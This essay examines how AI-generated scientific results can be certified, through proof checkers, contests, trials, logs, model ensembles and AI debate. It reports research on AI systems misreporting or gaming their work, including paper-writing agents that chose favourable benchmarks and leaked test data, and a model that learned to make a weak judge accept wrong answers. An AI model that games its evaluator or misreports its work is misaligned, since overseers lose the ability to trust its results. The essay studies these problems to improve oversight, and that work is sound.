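### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Some AI results are easier to check. In July 2026 Alpöge announced that he had found, with Claude Fable 5, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about functions built from polynomials. The counterexample is a specific formula that people can test by calculation, and others verified it within a day in Isabelle, another proof language.

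The manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October were much harder to assess. Liu counts 722 of them in 372 families of related results, which an unreleased model produced after attempting about 4,000 problems. They listed no human authors, only "OpenAI". Some came with Lean proofs, but about half were unverified at release. Within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

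Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that figure includes only mistakes that people noticed in the first few days, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate. A kernel catches a sign error because the next step no longer follows. A human reader can easily miss one, especially in an otherwise competent and fluent manuscript.

People can also ask other AI systems to review proofs written in English. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking system he presents as one of his group's own, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. He doesn't say in his summary how serious the mistakes were, and he chose the cases to show what the system can do. In another example, three leading models reviewed a number theory manuscript for 12 rounds and found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error. So when an AI reviewer reports no mistakes, that is some evidence that a proof is right,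 but much weaker evidence than a check by a kernel.

By November other mathematicians had begun to formalise the results. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several such projects. One person independently formalised OpenAI's argument for a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, with 11/12 in place of 1/2, and Kontorovich wrote a direct Lean proof of the corresponding result for the zeta function. Others checked whether OpenAI's formal statements matched the manuscripts.

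The paper also shows how a Lean certificate can mislead people about what someone has proved. The Calderón problem is whether electrical measurements on an object's surface determine how well its interior conducts electricity. OpenAI published a Lean proof for its family of results on this problem, but that proof concerns a case in which the measurements do *not* determine the interior's conductivity. It doesn't cover the theorem in the paper's title, which concerns a different kind of conductivity. A reader who saw only that the family had a Lean proof could easily assume that it covered both results.

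Formalising everything would take time, but less than it used to. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) describes an earlier result by Alpöge and a colleague on the zeros of the zeta function, which took a further 17 hours to formalise in Lean. Even so, the paper reports that most of the large claims it lists from that autumn were still awaiting independent verification in November. Finding more people who can compare the formal statements with the manuscripts is harder than adding computers.

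### The Navier–Stokes claims

The formal statement of OpenAI's best-known claim is itself in dispute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in finite time, which they call blowup. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that blowup can happen in three dimensions when an outside force acts on the fluid, along with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines.

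Liu stresses that the proof does not address the problem without a force, and reports disputes over both the credit for the proof and whether its formal statement faithfully captures the informal one. Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem allows an outside force in the version that requires a proof of breakdown, but the force must be smooth and fade quickly. If a formal statement permitted a rougher force, the theorem could be true without solving the prize problem. A kernel can confirm all 230,000 lines without establishing that the formal statement matches the prize problem, and only specialists in fluid equations are well placed to judge whether it does.

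On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge posted a proof of blowup without a force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. They too had relied heavily on AI, and their Lean library has about 600,000 lines. Liu wrote later that month that nobody had checked the proof independently and that they had not released its numerical part. Until they do, outsiders cannot repeat the whole check. For now, OpenAI's result has a machine-checked proof, but the statement it proves is disputed.

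### A rival proof by a human

Hours after Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced another by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had written a 900-page draft without AI. Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months before but had not finished writing it, according to Understanding AI.

His draft is less than a two-hundredth of the length people quoted for Alpöge's proof and is written in ordinary mathematical language. If it is correct, it may help people understand why the hypothesis is true much sooner than 17 million lines of code will. But nobody has been able to certify it in a day. Mathematicians have to read it themselves, as Hales's referees did, and they were still working through it in late November. According to Hadari and Koberda, Vakil reported that some readers had used AI to look for mistakes and had identified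 possible problems.

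## Certifying empirical claims that no proof checker can settle

A proof checker needs no information about the outside world, because it only checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Testing a claim about a material, a storm or a drug requires measurements, and these usually fit more than one explanation, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made about 40 new materials in 17 days. Its software identified each product by comparing its X-ray pattern with the one expected for the intended material. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was new. About two-thirds were probably known materials that contain the same elements as the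 intended ones in a less orderly arrangement. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, so neither a match nor formal verification of the software's reasoning could show which one the robots had made.

King sees one advantage for experimenters, because nature doesn't try to mislead them. But people and AI systems still choose which measurements to make and which to report, and a good test removes some of those choices.

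### Predicting a protein's shape before anyone has published it

CASP, the contest in which AlphaFold2 demonstrated its accuracy, collects predictions of protein shapes before the answers are public. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have asked laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have just worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Competitors receive only each protein's sequence of amino acids, the units that make up its chain, and must predict its shape. Assessors who are not competing then compare the predictions with the laboratories' structures, without knowing which group made which prediction.

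The main score is the average of four percentages, which are the shares of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their positions as measured in the laboratory. If those percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the score is 82. AlphaFold2's median score in 2020 was 92.4. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory results.

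AlphaFold2's scores were so good that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated, according to a report in *Science*. One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, tested it on a protein whose shape his own laboratory had failed to work out in ten years, so nobody could have leaked the answer. His team used AlphaFold2's prediction to interpret their old X-ray data in half an hour.

This is strong evidence that AlphaFold2 works on proteins like those in the test. But the test proteins are not a random sample of all proteins, because laboratories can only offer proteins whose shapes they can determine, and some proteins have no fixed shape. Deep learning's success with proteins also did not extend to RNA at once. When CASP added RNA in 2022, groups that combined older methods with expert guidance did better than those that relied on deep learning.

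By 2026, doubts about predicted structures had shifted from single proteins to how other molecules attach to them. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites an analysis of 74 structures of GPCRs, a family of receptors that many drugs act on. AlphaFold 3 captured the receptors' overall shape but often misplaced the molecules bound to them, and drug designers need to know both. The paper also cites evidence that some predictions the system rated as highly reliable contain errors.

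CASP depends on people willing to fund it. In August 2025, *Science* reported that the contest was close to running out of money because the US National Institutes of Health had not renewed its grant.

### Forecasts scored every day

CASP produces roughly a hundred results every two years, whereas a weather service can score thousands of predictions a day. It can compare Monday's forecast for Thursday with Thursday's measurements from weather stations, balloons and satellites. Nobody can leak the answers to a forecaster because the weather has not happened yet. If a model gets worse, its users can find out within weeks.

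Traditional forecasting programs solve equations for how air and heat move. AI models instead learn from decades of weather records how the atmosphere usually changes over a few hours, then apply that step repeatedly to forecast further ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one as a regular service in February 2025, and the US weather service followed in December. By 2026, both agencies could compare their AI and physics-based forecasts every day. In preliminary figures for the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, reported by Ars Technica, Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storm position were off by about 300 kilometres on average, compared with about 670 for the main US physics-based model.

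Someone still has to choose the score, and a poor choice can reward useless forecasts. Suppose 10 millimetres of rain will fall on one of two towns, each equally likely. A forecaster who names one town is exactly right half the time and wrong about both towns the other half. If the score is the average squared error, where lower is better, she gets 0 or 100, for an average of 50. A forecaster who predicts 5 millimetres for both towns always gets 25, even though he is never right about either. AI models trained to minimise this kind of error tend to blur their forecasts in the same way. Weather services therefore use several scores, including some that test whether a model's stated probabilities are accurate.

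Daily scoring also requires outcomes that arrive soon. Nobody can score a projection of the climate in 2080 in time to decide how high to build a sea wall.

### Trials and repeated experiments

A doctor needs to know what a treatment would change, and a good forecast of what will happen does not by itself show that. Researchers can find out by giving the treatment to a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing the two halves. They do not need to understand the treatment or the reasoning of whoever proposed it.

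Swedish researchers tested an AI system for breast screening in this way, with about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. For the rest, the system sorted the scans by risk, and only the riskiest went to two radiologists. The researchers then counted the cancers that doctors found between screening rounds, many of which screening might have caught earlier. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 of these cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was good evidence that the system had not made screening meaningfully worse. Earlier results showed that it had cut the radiologists' reading by 44%.

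Trials can also test a single claim that came from an AI system. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a lung-scarring disease and to design a drug that acts on it. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The trial mainly tested safety, and each of those two groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the result justifies running a larger trial but not yet prescribing the drug.

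Trials are slow and expensive, and they measure average effects in the people who took part. The Swedish result applies only to that version of the system in that screening programme. Fixed rules for trials can also go wrong, as they did in the antidepressant trials.

The usual safeguard against a lucky or mistaken result is for someone else to repeat the work. Mo recalls a 2015 project that repeated psychology studies and got significant results again in only 36% of them. But a repeat can share the original's faults, as OPERA's second measurement did. If another laboratory had repeated the A-Lab's experiments and identified the products with the same software, it would probably have made the same mistakes. The critics found those mistakes by analyzing the X-ray data differently, without remaking any of the materials.

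### Trusting a method for its record

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend reliance on such tests in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), where they call their view computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. A scientist may therefore believe the results of a simulation she can't follow, provided that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek give four kinds of evidence for reliability:

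- Tests show that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results fit the world.
- The results stay much the same when researchers vary the model's assumptions.
- Similar models have a history of success.
- Experts in the subject judge the model and its results to be sound.

They were writing about simulations, but Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma later applied the view to medical AI. The view suits weather models well. A language model has no physical equations to solve correctly, so trust in it has to depend more on its track record.

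The main objection to reliabilism concerns new domains. A method's record depends on how one describes the question. AlphaFold 3 has a good record on the shapes of receptors and a poor one on the molecules bound to them, so the question of whether it is reliable "on proteins" has no useful answer. Reliabilists can reply that scientists should use the record for the narrowest relevant kind of question. But a narrower kind includes fewer past cases, and a truly new phenomenon has none. Scientists then depend on experts to judge whether the new question is similar enough to the old ones, which is hard when the method is opaque and the experts cannot see what it relies on.

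It can be hard to judge whether an AI model is reliable on cases unlike its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed every hurricane stronger than Category 2 from a weather model's training data. The model then consistently underestimated the strongest storms. But when they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from those in other basins. A forecaster would have been badly wrong to trust the model's general record in the first case, but too cautious in the second if they refused to use it on anything new.

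Žliobaitė points out that programs for explaining an AI system's output can show which features of an image influenced a measurement without showing that the measurement is valid for a given purpose. People who use an AI system often did not build it and may not know what data it learned from or where it tends to fail.

The US Food and Drug Administration deals with this by judging a model only for a specific role. Its framework, published as draft guidance in January 2025, applies when a company uses AI to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company first states its question and the exact role the model will play, which the FDA calls the context of use. It then rates the risk, plans tests to match that risk, runs them, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

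The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home without 24-hour monitoring. This is high risk on both counts. In another, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of medicine, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of them independently, so the risk is lower. If a model's tests are not convincing enough, the company can test it further or collect other evidence so that the decision relies less on the model.

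In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten shared principles for AI in drug development. The principles call for a clear context of use and testing in proportion to the risk. The FDA's framework does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs. This exclusion seems reasonable, because a drug candidate still has to go through laboratory tests and trials, however a company found it.

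### Right answers from bad reasoning

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* that it is a mistake to ignore reasoning when certifying results, as the tests so far do. They ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required the agent to follow a procedure, such as simulating a molten material. Others required it to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent had to identify metal ions in a solution by adding chemicals and watching what happened, with a limited amount of the sample.

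The researchers then examined the written records of a selection of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models they were testing, labelled each step, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief, and marked how the steps connected. On 25 records that people also labelled, the model agreed with them 95.7% of the time.

In 68% of the records, the agent collected evidence and then did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without testing it. It revised a belief because evidence contradicted it in only 26%, and ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%. The software that organised the agents' work made little difference. Agents often scored near the maximum on guided procedural tasks, but even the best scored below 60% on the broadest versions of the ion task and of a task that involved identifying unknown molecules.

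Agents ignored evidence most often in the procedural tasks (82%), where they did best, and least often in the hypothesis-testing tasks (60%), which complicates the argument. Some of what the researchers counted as ignored evidence may have been routine output that needed no response. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, were also old by late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful because it can reveal faults that a score would not show.

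Suppose a chemist's samples contain either silver or lead. Adding salt can produce a white solid in both cases, but ammonia dissolves only the silver one. If nearly all the samples contain silver, an agent that answers "silver" whenever it sees a white solid will almost always be right until the laboratory receives samples from a lead mine. Anyone who reads the agent's log before then can see that it never added ammonia.

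Good results excuse bad reasoning when someone checks each result separately. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Only 22% to 35% of the individual designs worked, but a laboratory test identified the ones that did, so how Claude arrived at them hardly matters. Mo makes the same point with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but chemists accepted it because of the evidence he and others later gave.

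Sometimes an AI agent's account of its work is itself the evidence for an empirical claim. If the agent reports that three analyses support its conclusion, a reader who can't repeat them is trusting it to have run all three and to have taken account of any that contradicted the conclusion.

### A log in place of a reputation

Unlike a colleague, an AI agent can't lose its reputation by giving an unreliable account of its work, and Mo adds that its answers to questions may not match what it did. She proposes replacing social accountability with "observable workflows", in which research software would automatically record every instruction, action and result, along with which data supported which conclusion. If someone later found a fault in a dataset, the software would flag everything that depended on it.

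Luo and colleagues (2025) studied two AI systems that write research papers. The systems picked favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics and selected results after seeing them. The researchers needed the logs and code to detect these faults, which readers of the finished papers could easily have missed.

Few people will have time to read the logs of an agent that works for weeks, so Mo suggests automatic checks for everything, human inspection of random samples, and full review for the most important claims. Sampling is good at finding frequent errors. If 5% of an agent's 10,000 steps are faulty, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has more than a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty step. But if a single faulty step ruins the result, she has only a 1% chance of finding it. Full review is therefore hard to avoid when one mistake could be dangerous.

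Logs are also not a full substitute for accountability. A log can show that an agent skipped a test, but it gives nobody a reason to run the test next time unless someone is penalized for skipping it. Mo accepts this in practice by requiring a named person to be responsible for verifying each AI contribution.

### An enzyme system with two discoverers

Logs can also help establish who made a discovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, which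 are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that in some viruses that infect bacteria, a series of short repeated sequences sat beside the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein.

Anthropic acknowledged that other researchers had already identified the enzyme. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein as parts of a larger system.

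Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is listed as a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He said his group had recognised the repeats more than a year before the announcement but had not published the finding. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew of these systems.

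Mestre had also shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that he cannot show the company took his work. He thinks it more likely that its scientists knew more beforehand and guided the search more closely than the announcement suggested.

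Anthropic's announcement contained several claims that need different kinds of certification. Other biologists can look for the repeats in the DNA sequences. The system's function was still unknown when Anthropic announced it, and finding it will take laboratory work. Mestre disputes the comparison with CRISPR, saying in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that the two are nothing alike. Neither the sequences nor the experiments can show whether Claude found the system largely by itself.

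Whether Claude found the pattern independently affects the strength of the evidence as well as who gets credit. If Claude and the Copenhagen group each recognised it independently, their findings support each other, as in any replication. If Claude had learned of the pattern from Mestre's drafts, or Anthropic's scientists had steered it towards the pattern, the agreement between the two findings would be much weaker evidence. It would also be weaker evidence that Claude can make such discoveries in areas nobody has explored.

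Anthropic could settle part of this by publishing the agents' instructions and logs, since its report did not give the exact prompts. These would show how closely people had directed the search, but not what Claude had learned in training. To check that, an outside auditor would need access to the training data and Mestre's permission to compare it with his unpublished drafts.

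## Settling disagreements between AI systems

The chemist who doubted an AI system's prediction had only one system to weigh against her own opinion. Suppose she now consults two, from different companies. Each correctly predicts the outcome of 95% of proposed reactions, compared with 80% for her. One system predicts that a reaction will work, and the other predicts that it will fail. She can't defer to the system with the better record, because their records are equally good.

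Her own opinion counts for more here than it did against a single system. If she and the two systems make their mistakes independently, the systems' answers cancel out, and the one she agrees with is right 80% of the time. But a reaction on which two good systems disagree is probably harder than most. If she is right about only 60% of such reactions, her opinion is not much better than a coin toss, and she needs other evidence about which system to believe.

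### Goldman's two-expert problem

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Scientists usually judge one another by starting from their own opinions about the subject, but a novice has no opinions about it that he trusts. A chemist judging AI systems that disagree is in between, since she has opinions about chemistry but knows they are less reliable than the systems' answers.

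Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for deciding which of two disagreeing experts to trust: their arguments, their interests, their track records, the agreement of other experts, and other experts' appraisals of them.

A novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but he may notice that one expert answers every objection while her rival leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more, though like Grundmann he is wary of quick, smooth answers. Both signs are nearly useless with language models, because a model can produce a fluent reply to any objection in seconds. The chemist can test this by telling the systems to swap sides. If each defends the opposite prediction just as well, she has learned only that both argue well. She can still use any premise she can check, such as a melting point or a cited paper.

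People judge human experts by their degrees and licences. The nearest equivalents for AI systems are benchmark scores and grades from other AI systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. So if the chemist's two systems are the best available, an AI grader will probably underrate both and may favour the one whose mistakes resemble its own.

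Goldman's example of evidence about interests is a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This kind of evidence helps the chemist only if the answer matters more to one AI company than to the other, for example because one also sells the catalyst. Both companies want to please customers, so that interest gives her no reason to prefer either system.

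Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence because a novice can sometimes check a prediction once the outcome is visible, as with the astronomer's comet. The chemist can collect such a record much faster for AI systems than for people, by asking both systems to predict the unpublished outcomes of 500 old reactions.

However, overall scores are little help in choosing between systems of similar accuracy. If one system is right 95% of the time and the other 94%, and their errors are independent, the better one is right in only about 55% of their disagreements. The chemist should count how often each system was right on the old reactions where they disagreed. The 500 reactions would include only about 50 of these, enough to reveal a large difference between the systems but not a small one.

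### Why counting votes misleads

The remaining evidence is whether others agree. The chemist could ask eight more systems and go with the majority. Goldman warns against this with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but even a hundred followers agreeing with him provides no further evidence that he is right.

He makes the point with probabilities. When a second source agrees with a first, its agreement multiplies the odds that they are right by the chance that the second would agree if the first were right, divided by the chance that it would agree if the first were wrong. A blind follower agrees either way, so this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

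Suppose two AI systems answer questions with four options, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the second will agree with a correct answer 80% of the time. It will agree with a wrong one less than 7% of the time, because it must make a mistake and then happen to pick the same one of three wrong options. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 12. Now suppose the second system is wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong, and that it then picks the same wrong answer 60% of the time. It will agree with a wrong answer 30% of the time, and agreement multiplies the odds by only about 3.

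Statisticians use a simple formula for the number of independent opinions that a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of systems and r is the average correlation between their errors, 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the systems always go wrong together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. If each vote has a chance p of being right, one vote has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/n. An average correlation of r between pairs of votes raises this to p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have that same variance.

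Ten systems with r = 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent opinions. Adding more systems hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

| Average correlation of errors | 3 systems | 10 systems | 100 systems | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

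The formula describes an average over many questions. A panel that is worth two opinions on average may be worth only one on a particular reaction, if all its members learned about that reaction from the same faulty paper.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

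Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, later measured the correlation between models' errors. Nine models from seven developers were given 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The average correlation of errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas Kohli calculated that equally accurate models with independent errors would have reached about 94% by majority vote. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

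These sentences are a severe test because people often disagree about them too, and some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But the pattern also appears where the answers depend less on interpretation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but counting votes could not show which one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent opinions.

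Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings from the same model are typically only as informative as one to two independent ratings.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 models was worth only about two votes when judging whether an answer was right, and up to 3.75 people when the aim was to reproduce how human opinion divides. They also improved panels of five or seven models by replacing one or two of the strongest with weaker ones that made different mistakes. This increased the panels' diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved their accuracy. The chemist should therefore choose a third system based on both its score and how much its mistakes differ from those of the first two.

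Most of these models were outdated by late 2026, and their successors may not have exactly the same correlations. But if better models share more of their mistakes, they will disagree less often as they improve, and their agreement won't become much more trustworthy.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed another approach, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers before a human judge who knows less than either. They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

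Suppose two systems give different totals for a list of a million numbers, which is too long for the judge to add up. The judge asks each system for the totals of the first and second halves. Because their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds the systems disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

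The theory generalises this example. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the 2018 result that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. Polynomial time roughly means that the judge's work grows at a manageable rate as problems get larger. PSPACE is a class of problems that includes working out who wins certain board games with perfect play. Most computer scientists believe that such a judge could not solve every problem in PSPACE alone.

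Real debaters don't play perfectly, and many scientific arguments are harder to split into parts than a sum is. A dishonest debater may also spread a mistake through a long argument so that an honest opponent can't find it.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between AI systems on questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. AI judges answered 76% of the questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on these tasks. Much of the gain in Khan's study may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judges could not see.

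Both teams also compared debate with "consultancy", in which one system argues for one answer. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did worse with a consultant made to defend the wrong answer half the time than with two debaters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that stronger consultants made judges less accurate. But a consultant that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline for debate.

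### The results of 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged the solution. In the debates, a critic also said whether it agreed before the judge decided. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

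In the pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests that the chemist adds something as a judge if she checks the claims the systems make about each other. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in these experiments, so she might ask for one good critique of each prediction and spend the rest of her time checking it.

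*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used human judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated factual questions on ten unfamiliar subjects, such as mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy changed little with a single consultant, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

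Accuracy did improve, but 57.6% is still poor for a choice between two answers. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. Combining separate judgements and giving confident judges more weight raised accuracy to 65.3%. Another experiment, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), found that human judges often sided with debaters whose arguments exploited their cognitive biases.

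Among AI judges without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When panels of three copies of one model discussed a debate, judges that held the correct minority view abandoned it 26% of the time, while judges that were wrongly in the minority switched to the correct answer only 18% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels of different models. Panels should therefore mix models and record each one's vote before showing it the others' opinions.

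Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model rather than to settle a single question. They rewarded the model when a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions to mathematics problems. Without an opponent, the model gradually learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. When they also trained it to criticise solutions, the judge stayed reliable for longer and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when training used the true answers. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured its long criticisms. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room for good arguments.

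### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who ran an industrial research laboratory near Boston, proposed a similar arrangement for human experts, which became known as the science court. Officials often had to decide on new technologies while scientists contradicted one another in public. Kantrowitz thought that scientists who had campaigned for one side should not also judge the facts.

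In Kantrowitz's plan, each side would choose an advocate to present evidence and cross-examine the other side's advocate. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. They would publish their findings about the facts and leave policy decisions to elected officials. A government task force he led recommended a trial run in 1976, but the government never carried it out.

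Critics doubted that the judges in a science court could separate facts from values. Whether a risk is "negligible," for example, depends on who bears it and what they get in return, though the word may sound like a finding of fact. Critics also feared that people would treat the court's findings as final while the science was still changing. The plan came closest to use in Minnesota in the late 1970s, where farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land. Governor Rudy Perpich offered a science court to examine the line's effects on health and safety. The farmers also wanted to dispute whether the line was necessary, and the parties never agreed on terms.

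Using AI systems as advocates would make such hearings much cheaper, but it wouldn't settle what a hearing should cover. The format suits the chemist's dispute better than Minnesota's, because nobody disagrees about what she is trying to make. She can also run an experiment, while Kantrowitz's judges could only weigh existing evidence.

### From an argument to a test

Suppose the chemist runs the disputed reaction and it fails. The system that predicted success now attributes the failure to water in the solvent, while the other attributes it to heat destroying the catalyst, and the result is consistent with both explanations.

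She should begin by finding the exact point on which the systems differ. She can ask each to list its reasoning in numbered steps and mark the first step in the other's list that it rejects. Some disagreements are about aims rather than facts. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson 2025) describes a British advisory committee that recommended against Covid vaccines for children aged 12 to 15 because it was uncertain about their safety. The US health agency recommended the vaccines because it disagreed with the committee about medical facts. The British government then authorised them partly because it was also considering disruption to schools, and more safety data could not have settled its difference with the committee.

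Once two AI systems clearly disagree about a mathematical fact, a scientist can have the disputed step written in Lean, ask one system to prove it and the other to disprove it, and use independent proof checkers to settle the matter. Agreeing on the formal statement may also reveal that the systems were answering different questions.

For an empirical question, she needs a test whose outcome the systems predict differently. Repeating the failed reaction would be useless, because both predict another failure. Changing the water and the heat separately gives her two useful runs and a control:

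| Run | If water is to blame | If heat is to blame |
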